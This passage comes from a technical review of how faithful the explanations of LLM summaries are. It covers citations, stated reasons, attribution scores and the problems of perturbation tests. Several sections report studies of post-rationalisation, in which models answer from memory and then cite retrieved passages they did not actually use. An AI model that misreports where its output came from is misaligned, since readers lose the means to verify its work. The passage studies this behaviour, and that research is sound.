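The model reads more than the selected passages and its own earlier sentences, although the formula suggests these are its only inputs. It receives each document with the selected passages highlighted, and the document is cut off only after its last highlight. If the highlight in the Whitby item is "cracked two of its three piers", the model can still read about floodwater in the same sentence and about the bridge in the sentence before. The earlier summary sentences can also pass on content from other groups.

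Human judges found 109 summary sentences whose highlights did not fully support them. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the highlight or an adjacent one. Slobodkin and colleagues reasonably point out that this does little harm to a reader who is checking facts, but the highlights are incomplete for someone who wants to know what the model used.

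A second version groups the passages and writes the whole summary in one call. The table compares both with plain Gemini and with a baseline that cites whole documents while it writes.

| | Plain Gemini | Citing whole documents | Separate steps | Grouping and writing in one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 19.0 | 20.3 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| Sentences supported by their citations (automatic check) | | 88.7% | 79.5% | 72.8% |
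| Cited text per sentence, in tokens | | 844 | 93 | 75 |

The single-call version avoids the loss in ROUGE, but it loses the separation that made the explanation credible, because the model can draw on every highlight while writing any sentence. Only the model's plan links a sentence to its group of highlights. The human evaluation covered only this version. Evaluators needed 22 seconds to check a summary sentence's support, compared with 47 seconds with whole-document citations, but they found full support less often (79.9% against 89.3%).

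Because the method needs only text in and text out, it should work with the proprietary LLMs of 2026. An engineer could make it as strict as EASE by copying the selected passages into a fresh prompt without the documents. It is uncertain how much quality a current LLM would lose that way, since the losses measured here come from BART, LongT5 and an early Gemini model. The 2025 work on self-planning also selects sentences before writing its final summary, but it does so by applying ContextCite to a first summary the model has already written.

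### What "faithful by construction" covers

DeYoung and colleagues' label for classifiers that select and then predict fits a summariser only when the writing step has no access to the rest of the document, as in EASE and the modules of Saha and colleagues. Blueprint models and the highlighting method don't meet this condition. Even in EASE, the guarantee covers only which text the generator received. If the extractor passes on 16 sentences, finding out which of them mattered still requires ablation or attribution scores, as it does for any other summariser.

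Hiding text from the generator doesn't remove its parametric knowledge either. Suppose the evidence is sentence 4 alone and the summary still places the bridge in North Yorkshire. The county isn't in the evidence, so it probably came from the generator's weights, and a reader can detect this by comparing the summary with the evidence. But if the evidence includes sentence 1, the county's origin is as uncertain as with any other summariser. Similarly, the Whitby tree identifies the fusion module as the source of "because", but that module is itself a version of BART, and the tree doesn't explain why it added a causal link.

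Dividing the work makes such questions easier to investigate. A fusion module reads two sentences, so computing exact Shapley values for its output takes only four runs. The extractor in EASE gives each sentence a probability of selection, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply to its choices without a scalarizer. For example, deleting sentence 1 and measuring the change in sentence 4's probability would help explain why the extractor chose sentence 4.

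Staged designs also help developers trace omissions. When an ordinary summariser leaves out the £2.4 million repair cost, a developer can't easily tell where in the model the figure was lost. In EASE, either the extractor dropped sentence 3, so the generator never received the figure, or the generator received it and left it out. If the extractor dropped the sentence, a developer can check how far it fell below the cutoff and whether a larger budget would have included it.

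## Citations and reasons written by the model itself

Chatbots usually explain their summaries with more text rather than with attribution scores or a tree of operations. They may add a numbered link to a source passage after a sentence, or write a paragraph about what the summary will include and why. Anyone can read these explanations, and most kinds can be used with proprietary models. But readers can't tell from the text alone whether an explanation describes what the model did.

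### How models and programs produce them

To get citations generated with the summary, a developer labels every sentence of the document, and the model writes the labels into its text like any other tokens. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, describe this as two alternating steps. If *C* is the document, *Q* the request, *r*_i a statement and *e*_i its citation, then

$$r_i \sim p(\,\cdot \mid C, Q, r_1, e_1, \dots, r_{i-1}, e_{i-1})$$

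$$e_i \sim p(\,\cdot \mid C, Q, r_1, e_1, \dots, r_{i-1}, e_{i-1}, r_i)$$

The model chooses the citation *e*_i after it has finished writing the statement *r*_i, so the citation can't have influenced that statement, though it can influence the next one. The citation may still be accurate, just as a person may correctly recall where they read something.

A separate program can instead add citations to the finished text by looking for the closest passages. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because the matching ignores how the model wrote its answer. A matched citation can still point to the passage the model used, but only by chance. This is more likely in summarisation than in other tasks, because the model has at least received the document that the program searches.

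*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), which studies question answering, aligns model-generated citations with the closest matching passages. In one comparison with a Qwen model, this raised the score for finding the exact supporting text from 6.18 to 24.23 but lowered the score for citing the right documents from 58.08 to 49.25.

A model can be prompted to give reasons for its summary either before or after writing it. Only reasons given before the summary, as a chain of thought, can influence it, because the model has them in its context as it writes.

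### What a citation can be right about

Suppose the model cites sentence 4 after "will close a flood-damaged bridge to drivers in March" in the Whitby summary. A reader might take the citation to mean that sentence 4 supports the statement, that it resembles the statement, or that the model used it, and any of these can be true without the others.

Sentence 2, about floodwater cracking the piers, supports "flood-damaged" but shares hardly any wording with it. If the summary said that the bridge would close to pedestrians from 1 March, sentence 4 would closely resemble that statement but contradict it, and the model might well have used sentence 4. Sentence 1 supports "North Yorkshire" even if the county came from the model's weights. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife, which contains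 the word "Berlin" but doesn't support the answer.

### Measuring whether the passage backs the sentence

The "According to *P*, *s*" test is the core of Rashkin and colleagues' Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) framework. The system must supply the passages *P* along with its statement *s*. The statement must be a standalone proposition, meaning a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when it applies. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies, but "He was 25 years old" does not.

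Most sentences in running text depend on earlier ones for their meaning. Raters therefore judge the explicature, which is the sentence rewritten to make sense without its context. If the Whitby summary continued "It will stay open to pedestrians", the explicature would be something like "The Mill Lane bridge in Whitby will stay open to pedestrians after it closes to cars on 1 March". Sentence 4 doesn't name the bridge, so a complete citation would need sentence 1 as well. Raters first decide whether they can interpret a sentence, then whether the source supports it. Their agreement was moderate to high in trials on summaries, conversational answers and descriptions of tables.

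Some judgements depend on what the rater already knows. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, the source gives the running times of three films, and the statement gives the total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. To accept the statement, a rater has to add the numbers and know that these films make up the trilogy. A rater also needs outside knowledge to accept "the town of Whitby", because the news item never calls Whitby a town.

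AIS measures only whether the passage supports the statement. The definition doesn't refer to the model's computation, so raters could apply it equally well to a journalist's summary with citations that someone else added later. Rashkin and colleagues also leave the quality of the source to other measures.

### Finding the source sentences of a summary

*Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization* (Suhara and Alikaniotis, 2024) defines source sentences as the input sentences that contain essential information for the summary. Annotators read each document and its summary, then labelled each sentence as a source if it would be valuable in writing the summary, or as a non-source if the summary did not need it. They then said whether they could have written the summary from the source sentences alone.

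The annotators worked through 2,000 pairs from XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, some with reference summaries and others with summaries by PEGASUS. They answered "no" to the last question for 47% of PEGASUS's XSum summaries and "partly" for another 15%. No choice of citations could fully support those summaries. Suhara and Alikaniotis dropped the pairs that failed this check, which left 1,211. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the summaries in which the model was most likely to have relied on its parametric knowledge.

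They then tested how well several methods rank source sentences above the rest. Their own method, perplexity gain, removes one sentence *s* from document *X* and measures how much less predictable the summary *Y* becomes:

$$R(s) = \mathrm{PPL}(Y \mid X_{\setminus s}) - \mathrm{PPL}(Y \mid X)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability, so for any one summary this gives the same ranking as leave-one-out with the log probability scalarizer. The table shows mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. LexRank scores sentences by how central they are to the document and does not use the summary.

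| Method | XSum, PEGASUS | XSum, reference | CNN/Daily Mail, PEGASUS | CNN/Daily Mail, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity gain | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| BERTScore similarity | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE similarity | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| LexRank | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Cross-attention, averaged | 0.48 | | 0.35 | |

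Similarity works best on CNN/Daily Mail, where PEGASUS mostly copies (only 3% of the words in its summaries are new, compared with 24% on XSum). Matching citations by similarity is therefore least reliable for more abstractive summaries, where readers most need help. Averaged cross-attention did worse than LexRank. The GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence of how well a current LLM would do.

These scores measure agreement with people about which sentences matter, not whether PEGASUS used them. The reference columns show this, because in XSum perplexity gain finds the source sentences of summaries PEGASUS didn't write almost as well as those of PEGASUS's own summaries.

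To test more directly whether the model uses the source sentences, Suhara and Alikaniotis gave PEGASUS only those sentences and had it summarise again. Its ROUGE-1 barely changed on CNN/Daily Mail (47.13 to 47.55), but it fell from 53.40 to 48.36 on XSum, and some of the new summaries contained invented content. The model apparently needs more than the sentences that support an XSum summary to write it. Part of the drop may be due to the unusual input, since a few sentences cut from an article read less smoothly than the full text.

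### Citing after the fact

Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter LLM that Cohere trained to answer questions from retrieved documents, relies on the documents it cites. They suspected that it post-rationalises, meaning that it answers from memory and then looks for a document that supports the answer. Cohere's prompt has the model predict which documents are relevant, predict which to cite, write an answer without citations, and then write one with citations.

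The model first answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short statement it had cited, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. They reasoned that a bare phrase with no factual context should not be cited, so a model that cites it is probably matching words.

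| Document that received the phrase | Questions | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The 12% is 116 of the 936 cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer. Across the three conditions, the original statement reappeared 63 to 70% of the time.

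The 57% figure is the share of doctored documents that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised. A passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" is also more reasonable to cite than a random page with the same ending, and the model may have actually used it. That explanation is less plausible for the random documents, 12% of which the model cited. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model answers, and that checking this would require looking at the model's internal states.

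Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test on five sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Llama-3.1-8B. They picked a value that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and repeated the question. A model that still gave the original value must have known it from training. This happened for 1.2% of the usable answers with the smallest Qwen model, 13.3% with the largest, and 15.7% with Llama. In the four largest models, between 89% and 100% of these answers still included a citation, about the same share as among answers that followed the passages.

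The percentages depend on the false value. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. The size of the later change shouldn't matter if the test recorded where the first answer came from, so the test seems partly to measure how implausible a date the model will accept. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the best detector they tried shows what information a model had rather than what it used.

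Editing documents is also easy to get wrong. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers changed the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. Tests that edit or delete a sentence in a news article therefore need a check that the headline doesn't give the answer away.

They also asked whether automatically checking that the cited passage supports the answer could catch answers from memory. Natural language inference models did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues argue that no such check could succeed, because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This is right for unedited documents, but it can't explain their result, since the edits had removed the original value from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the value in none of the 35 answers from memory, so an accurate checker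 should have rejected all of them. Instead, they received a higher average score (0.329) than the answers that followed the passages (0.214). The experiment mainly shows that these checkers fail to detect a wrong date.

### From answering questions to summarising

Neither study tested summaries, where there is reason to expect less post-rationalisation. A model can answer "What is the capital of Germany?" from memory, but it needs a source document to summarise yesterday's council meeting. In Xu and Durrett's experiments with BART, about 70% of the tokens in XSum summaries depended on the document.

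The risk remains for background details, such as the county in the Whitby summary or a politician's first name, and for summaries of famous books. It is probably also higher when a model summarises several documents on the same event, because the model must choose among sources that agree, as it does in question answering. Within a single document, a more likely error is citing the wrong one of two equivalent sentences. If the model took the cost of the bridge from sentence B but cited C, the citation would misidentify the sentence the model used, and a reader would not notice.

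Abbas and colleagues' method would transfer easily to summaries. If the source were edited to place Whitby in Kent, one could check whether a summary that still says "North Yorkshire" also cites sentence 1. But long texts offer fewer opportunities for such edits. In ELI5, a dataset of long explanatory answers, only 132 of 800 answers contained a value the researchers could change. Of the 89 that gave a clear result, four came from memory.

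### Training a summariser to cite

Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026), in *sui-1*, fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to summarise long documents with a source label after each claim. A proprietary LLM wrote the 22,152 training summaries, mostly of German documents. An automatic check tested whether every cited label existed in the document, and 95.2% of the summaries passed. The check did not compare the claim with the sentence behind the label. The filters also removed summaries whose citations clustered together, so the even spacing of citations in the model's summaries comes partly from how the training data was selected.

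On 225 test examples, an LLM judge gave the fine-tuned Mistral model 84.2% overall, up from 49.9% before fine-tuning. Nearly all of the gain came from format, coverage and following instructions. The score for adding no unsupported facts stayed at 0.905. None of the five criteria tested whether the cited sentences back the claims, so the evaluation can't show that the citations are correct, let alone faithful.

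Chuang and colleagues tried to make citations reflect what the model used, by training with deletion. Their reward for a citation that names the sentences *E* is its comprehensiveness minus its sufficiency, with both measured as losses in the statement's log probability. The full-document terms cancel, leaving

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

In the bridge document, B and C both give the cost. Citing C alone earns a reward of −0.5 − (−0.4) = −0.1 per token. If the summary's average log probability is −0.4 when the model reads only B and C, citing both earns −0.4 − (−2.1) = 1.7. The reward therefore trains the model to cite every copy of a fact, whichever one it used, which helps a reader who wants to check the cost.

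Chuang and colleagues applied the reward in two ways. First, they had LongCite-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained to cite, propose ten citations for each statement, and kept the one with the highest reward. Second, they trained the model to prefer these improved citations to its original ones. The statements in each training pair were the same, so the training taught the model to cite differently, not to depend more on what it cited. They also padded the shorter citations with random nearby sentences, because otherwise the model would have learned simply to cite more.

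GovReport, one of the five datasets, consists of long government reports to summarise. GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement and whether each cited passage was relevant, and the F1 score combines these two judgements.

| System | Citation F1 on GovReport |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to cite | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to cite | 79.8 |
| ContextCite on Llama-3.1-8B, 32 ablations | 75.6 |
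| ContextCite on Llama-3.1-8B, 256 ablations | 78.8 |
| LongCite-8B, as first published | 78.5 |
| LongCite-8B, rerun by Chuang and colleagues | 84.5 |
| LongCite-8B, best of ten citations | 89.3 |
| LongCite-8B, after preference training | 89.1 |

The improvement of nearly five points is smaller than the six-point difference between the published and rerun scores for the same model. The average over all five datasets is more reassuring, because the two scores were closer (72.0 and 73.8) and using both methods together raised the average to 79.1.

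The benchmark measures only whether cited passages support the statements. It shows that rewarding influence can improve support, but not that the new citations are more faithful. Testing that would require deleting the cited sentences from reports not used in training. ContextCite's lower scores are ambiguous for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues attribute them to less accurate estimates, but a method would also score lower if it correctly identified a sentence that influenced a statement without supporting it.

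### Whether stated reasons predict the next summary

A stated reason can be checked against the model's later behaviour, though not against a passage. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for CNN/Daily Mail summaries in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. For example, a model might explain that the summary should give the key event and a quotation. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new articles to which the explanation should apply, the original model summarised them, and annotators counted how many of the elements named in the explanation appeared. The researchers call the proportion that appeared "precision".

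| Model that explained and summarised | Annotator | Reasons before the summary | Reasons after the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | People | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.74 | 0.66 |

This is the most direct test of stated reasons for summaries, and the results look good. On a second task, giving medical suggestions, however, precision with human annotators was only 0.51 and 0.59. Reasons given before the summary did better in the automatic evaluation but worse in the human one, so it isn't clear that a chain of thought is better.

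The way the researchers obtained these high figures makes them less impressive. They forbade the model to mention the topic or any detail of the article, and threatened a heavy penalty for being too specific. The resulting explanations contained advice that suits almost any news story. GPT-4 Turbo saw the explanation when it wrote the new articles, so the articles probably featured the elements mentioned in it prominently, and any competent summariser would have included them. Limpijankit and colleagues had no comparison group that predicted the summaries without seeing the explanation, so it is impossible to tell how much the explanations improved the predictions. Precision also ignores anything in the summary that the explanation did not mention. A reader could not learn from an explanation of this kind why the £2.4 million repair cost is missing from the Whitby summary.

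As a check, the researchers gave the model its old explanation while it summarised the new article, and precision rose to 1.00. This shows that a model can follow its stated reasons when given them as instructions, but not that those reasons guided the first summary.

Studies of other tasks face the same problem. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), the model writes an intermediate structure, such as a list of rubric scores, before its decision. The researchers then correct or alter the structure and check whether the decision changes as it should. In their tasks, a fixed rule, such as adding up the scores, determines the right decision. No such rule determines the right summary for a plan, but one could still change "give the closure date" to "give the repair cost" and check whether the summary changes. *RFEval* (2026) uses a weaker test, which requires that the reasoning and answer be consistent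 and that inserting contrary reasoning change the stance of at least one of them.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) argues that tests that edit the reasoning text overstate how much a model relies on it. The paper instead patches the activations of an altered step into the original run, at the tokens where the model stated that step, and counts the step as used only if the answer switches to the one the altered step implies. On a synthetic task, the more capable of two models relied on its steps more consistently, while the weaker model stopped relying on them as the problems became harder. This gives some hope that current LLMs use the reasoning they state, but tracing one answer through a chain of facts is far simpler than choosing the content of a summary.

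The wording of a stated reason is not evidence that it is faithful either. Droste and colleagues' model writes "I will begin with a brief opening overview" before its summaries. This wording comes from the training data, where a second LLM pass had rewritten sentences like "The summary should be structured..." in the first person to make them sound more natural. The plan may still shape the summary that follows it.

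Stated importance scores also have a mixed record. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, they beat the surrogate in one of six comparisons.

### Why readers may still want them

Most readers want to know whether the summary is right, and for that they need only a passage that supports each statement. Citations written by the model are good at providing one. LongCite-8B writes them in the same run as the summary, using a few extra tokens per statement, and on GovReport its citations supported the statements better than ContextCite's did after 256 ablations. Slobodkin and colleagues found that evaluators checked summary sentences in half the time with short citations as with whole-document citations.

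A citation can help a reader find an error even when it misreports where the error came from. If the model had supplied the wrong county from memory and cited sentence 1, a reader who checked that sentence would see the mistake. Readers can't check the model's stated reasons against the document in the same way. If the model claims that it left out the repair cost because the figure was too technical, a reader can confirm that the figure is in the document, but not why the summary omits it.

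## Why faithfulness is hard to measure when the text is generated

An investigator can test a citation, a stated reason or an attribution score by changing the document and checking whether the summary changes as the explanation implies. With a classifier, the investigator compares one probability before and after the change. With a summary, the investigator must first decide what counts as a change, how to measure it, and what to put in place of any deleted text. Each decision can alter which explanation looks more faithful.

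### Two ways to test one phrase

Suppose a model generates "The North Yorkshire town of Whitby will close a flood-damaged bridge to drivers in March", and an explanation attributes "flood-damaged" to sentence 2 of the source, which reports that floodwater had cracked two piers. The obvious test is to delete sentence 2.

One option is to score the original tokens, supplying the earlier words of the summary each time. The probabilities in the table are invented.

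| Next token | With the full document | Without sentence 2 | Fall in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flood" | 0.60 | 0.002 | 5.70 |
| "-damaged" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "bridge" | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| "drivers" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

The score for "-damaged" hardly changes because "flood" already makes it predictable, just as "Sadiq" makes "Khan" predictable in Xu and Durrett's example. The small change is therefore not evidence that sentence 2 supplied the flood but not the damage. The total is still correct, because the falls in log probability for all the tokens add up to the fall for the whole summary. The earlier words distort only how that total is divided between tokens, so it is safer to read the scores by phrase or by fact.

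The same applies within words. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, give the example of a tokenizer that splits "Himalayas" into "Himal" and "ayas". They suggest treating the pieces of an input word as a single unit, and it makes sense to do the same for summary words.

Even the total log probability of a summary applies only to its exact wording. If deleting a sentence from the source made the model prefer "motorists" to "drivers", the log probability of the original summary, which used "drivers", would fall although the meaning had not changed.

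The other option is to have the model write a new summary. Without sentence 2, it might produce "Whitby will shut its Mill Lane bridge to cars on 1 March for eight months of repairs". This summary omits the flood, as the explanation predicts, but it also replaces "drivers" with "cars" and "close" with "shut", and adds the repairs. Some of these changes could have happened without the deletion, because a second run on the full document might give "A Whitby bridge damaged by floods will shut to cars from 1 March".

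The remedy is to measure the ordinary variation and subtract it. Let *y* be the original summary, *y*₁ to *y*_m new summaries of the full document, and *y*′₁ to *y*′_m summaries of the shortened one. Then

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{sim}(y, y_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{sim}(y, y'_i)$$

where sim is any measure of similarity. If the averages are 0.88 and 0.81, the effect of the deletion is 0.07. Someone who looked only at the second average might report a change of 0.19, most of which is noise.

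Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness, but the problem remains. If "close" has a probability of 0.41 and "shut" 0.40, a trivial edit to the document can reverse their ranking, and the model then generates every later word from a different beginning. Xu and Durrett similarly note that where BART was uncertain about the next word, any change to the article might shift its predictions greatly.

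Amara and colleagues note that most attribution methods explain the token the model happened to produce, although a different random seed can produce a different token and therefore a different explanation. They suggest explaining the model's distribution over likely tokens instead. For a summary, the closest equivalent is to explain how often the model mentions the flood across many runs. That would help someone who plans to keep using the summariser, but someone reading a single summary may care more about that one.

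When the model's probabilities are available, it is best to use both targets, the probability of a word and the content of the generated summaries. If deleting sentence 2 makes "flood" 300 times less probable and also reduces the summaries that mention a flood from 46 in 50 to 1 in 50, neither paraphrase nor the words supplied to the model can easily explain the result.

### The choice of scorer

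Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained the same outputs with six scalarizers to test how much the choice of scalarizer matters. One was the log probability of the original tokens, and the other five compared the original text with a regenerated one. For each pair of scalarizers, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of scores for the parts of a document.

They state the correlation in their text for only one pair of scorers, BERTScore and SUMM, which relies on a second summarisation model. It was 0.75 for DistilBART's summaries of XSum articles and 0.83 for another model's answers to questions. Log probability, the only one of the six scorers that uses the explained model's own probabilities, clearly differed from the rest. This difference matters because the SHAP library offers SUMM as a substitute for log probabilities when a model returns only text.

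A correlation as high as 0.75 still leaves room for important disagreements. With five sentences, moving the third-ranked sentence to the top gives a correlation of 0.7, but a reader who looks only at the top sentence would get a different explanation.

Scorers can also agree because they share components. SUMM and BARTScore gave very similar results, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues had used the same DistilBART model for both. But sharing a model doesn't always produce agreement. They also used a single model for BERTScore and an entailment-based scorer, whose results were not very similar.

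The choice of scorer can reverse a comparison between methods. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* tested seven methods and a random baseline on biographies written by Gemma-2-9B. Two of the seven methods rank as follows by the paper's faithfulness gap.

| Method | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own importance scores | 1st | 6th | 5th |
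| String matching | 5th | 2nd | 1st |

The paper uses entailment as its gold standard because it tolerates rewording. A natural language inference model normally chooses between entailment, contradiction and neutral, but the paper discards the neutral option, which can inflate the score when a fact is missing. Suppose a deletion changes "Council backs £4m bridge" to "Council backs new bridge". The new headline omits the cost without contradicting it, so the inference model might give neutral 0.97, entailment 0.02 and contradiction 0.01. Without the neutral option, the score is 0.02/0.03, or 0.67, as if most of the original headline had survived. A scorer for summaries should instead count the cost as missing.

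### Judging an explanation by the scorer that built it

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also built explanations of DistilBART's XSum summaries with each scalarizer and evaluated every explanation with three of them (log probability, BARTScore and BERTScore). When they evaluated with log probability or BARTScore, explanations built with the same scalarizer generally did best. They don't make this claim for BERTScore. Explanations built with log probability did well in all three evaluations, so they recommend log probability whenever it is available. For models that return only text, BERTScore came closest to log probability.

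An attribution method has an advantage when it is evaluated with the same scorer it uses, which makes the evaluation circular. For example, a crude scorer might count only the numbers two summaries have in common. For a Whitby summary that gives the date and the repair cost, an attribution method using this scorer would give high scores to sentences 3 and 4. Deleting those sentences would remove the numbers, so the perturbation curve would look excellent if it were computed with the same scorer. The evaluation would not show that the explanation had overlooked the flood.

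A matched test still has some value. C-LIME removes at most three units at a time to compute its scores, while the perturbation curve continues until at least half the tokens are gone, so the curve tests whether the scores hold up under larger deletions. But it can't show whether the scorer measures the wrong thing.

The remedy is to include an evaluation score that none of the compared methods used to produce its explanations. One comparison by Monteiro Paes and colleagues is an even stricter test because it evaluates C-LIME with the score its competitor used. On DistilBART, C-LIME used BERTScore and PartitionSHAP used log probability, and C-LIME could still outperform PartitionSHAP when both were evaluated with log probability. This is better evidence for C-LIME than a larger win on BERTScore would have been.

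The paper on energy-based surrogates takes a similar precaution. It uses only entailment to compare its surrogate with methods that have access to a model's internals or probabilities, on the grounds that a token-level judge would favour those methods. For biographies by Llama-3.1-8B, a version of LIME that used log probabilities still had a larger gap (0.149) than the text-only version (0.131) or the surrogate (0.108), so the log-probability version's lead doesn't depend on a judge that shares its scorer.

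### When deletion leaves unnatural text

When deleting words changes a model's behaviour, the model may be reacting to the missing information or to the odd text left behind. Amara and colleagues cite work showing that tests that instead swap words for a neutral placeholder favour explanation methods that highlight words unlike the placeholder.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh try to keep the text natural by having a second model, the editor, rewrite the highlighted words. They masked between 5% and 50% of the tokens in a text, gave the editor the text's label, and trained it to restore the original, so it learned to fill gaps in a way that suits a given label.

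The researchers mask the 10% of words that an attribution method ranks highest and give the editor Gemma-2b's second most likely label. If the rewritten text doesn't change Gemma's prediction, they mask 20%, and so on up to 50%. A better attribution method should need fewer steps. They used three editors, with between 1.4 and 6 billion parameters, on 200 texts from each of two sets of film reviews and one set of news articles.

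To test whether the edits were natural, an edited text was counted as abnormal if Gemma assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. The table gives the ranges for three attribution methods on one set of reviews.

| How the test changes the highlighted words | Abnormal to Gemma fine-tuned on the task | Abnormal to ordinary instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| An editor rewrites them | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
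| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Gemma's attention skips them | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask tokens replace them | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Unknown-word tokens replace them | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |

The way the text was changed also affected which attribution methods ranked highest. For the fine-tuned Gemma, all the ways of changing the text gave similar rankings. For the instruction-tuned Gemma, the three editors gave similar rankings, but the other replacements did not.

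Xu and Durrett seem to have found the opposite. On BART, they got similar results from removing whole sentences, which leaves the text grammatical, and from showing or masking isolated tokens, which does not. But their BART had been fine-tuned for summarisation, so this is consistent with the fine-tuned Gemma result. A current LLM that summarises on request is more like the instruction-tuned Gemma. The comparison is indirect, because Gemma-2b is small and was classifying texts, but it is reason enough not to rely on Xu and Durrett's result when testing an LLM with mask tokens.

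The low rates for the fine-tuned Gemma may also be weaker evidence than they seem, because the model may no longer assign low probability to odd text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier work in which fine-tuning weakened a model's general knowledge of language. The similar rankings are better evidence that the masks did little harm.

Rewriting also has a drawback, because the editor adds evidence as well as removing it. If it changes "a delight" to "a bore", the prediction may flip because of "bore", even if "delight" had mattered little. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier. More natural text does not always improve a test, either. Monteiro Paes and colleagues filled gaps with words suggested by BERT and saw no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

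Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested their method only on classification. A summary has no second most likely label for the editor to aim at, so anyone applying the method to summaries would have to choose the alternative. For the Whitby claim, an investigator could change sentence 2 to say that a lorry, not floodwater, had cracked the piers. If the new summary mentions a lorry-damaged bridge, that is stronger evidence than any deletion could give, because the summary has changed in a specific, predicted way.

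Such edits are the best option for names, dates and causes, but it is less clear how to edit a sentence whose only role was to make the bridge seem important. Deleting the whole sentence is a reasonable fallback in that case. The remaining sentences stay grammatical but are not always coherent. Without sentence 1, for example, "two of its three piers" no longer refers to anything.

Another remedy is to retrain the model on texts with gaps, so that gaps are no longer unusual input. Amara and colleagues mention this option, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out that it can be expensive. Retraining also produces a different model from the one that wrote the summary.

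### Repeated facts and combined sentences

Deleting a single sentence can misrepresent how two sentences are related. In the bridge document, either B or C is enough to supply the cost, so deleting only one of them should leave the cost in the summary. When BART wrote that Charlotte Dujardin had retired, it combined two sentences, and neither was enough alone, so deleting either one should remove the claim.

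| Relation between two sentences | Remove one | Keep only one | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Little change | The statement survives | The statement disappears |
| Both are necessary | The statement disappears | The statement disappears | The statement disappears |

Leave-one-out scores can therefore understate or overstate the joint effect of two sentences. They understate it for B and C, but when both sentences are necessary, each score equals the whole effect, so their sum counts it twice.

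Reporting both comprehensiveness and sufficiency helps distinguish the two relations. Testing every pair of sentences would be more thorough but is rarely practical, so an evaluator might test only pairs of similar sentences (to find repetition) or pairs that mention the same person or place (to find combinations). This would still miss a fact that the document repeats in quite different words.

### Words that need no source

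Some words in a summary have no useful source in the document. Amara and colleagues consider a generated token worth explaining only if some part of the input significantly influenced it, which often rules out words like "the" and "a". They argue that when no part of the input had such an influence, any explanation of the token can pass a faithfulness test and none is very informative to the user.

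Averaging effects over the whole summary makes explanation methods harder to compare, because tokens that don't depend on the document dilute the effects on those that do.

Leaving out all function words would be too crude because some depend heavily on the document, such as "not" in a summary that says the council will not close the bridge. Xu and Durrett's ablation is a better filter because it checks whether the document changes the prediction. But it should apply to whole phrases, or it would discard "Khan" in "Sadiq Khan" because the model can predict it from "Sadiq" without the document. An evaluator should also report how many words the filter removed, since a strict filter can leave only the easiest cases.

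Words from earlier in the summary cause a similar problem. Xu and Durrett advise against scoring them together with the document, because recent words are always relevant and tend to obscure the document's influence.

### Why human judgement cannot supply the answer

These remedies would be easier to assess if someone knew the true explanation of a summary. Dhaini and colleagues describe comparison with human annotations as evaluation against "ground truth". They call for more datasets like ExplainMeetSum, in which people marked the sentences that explain each meeting summary.

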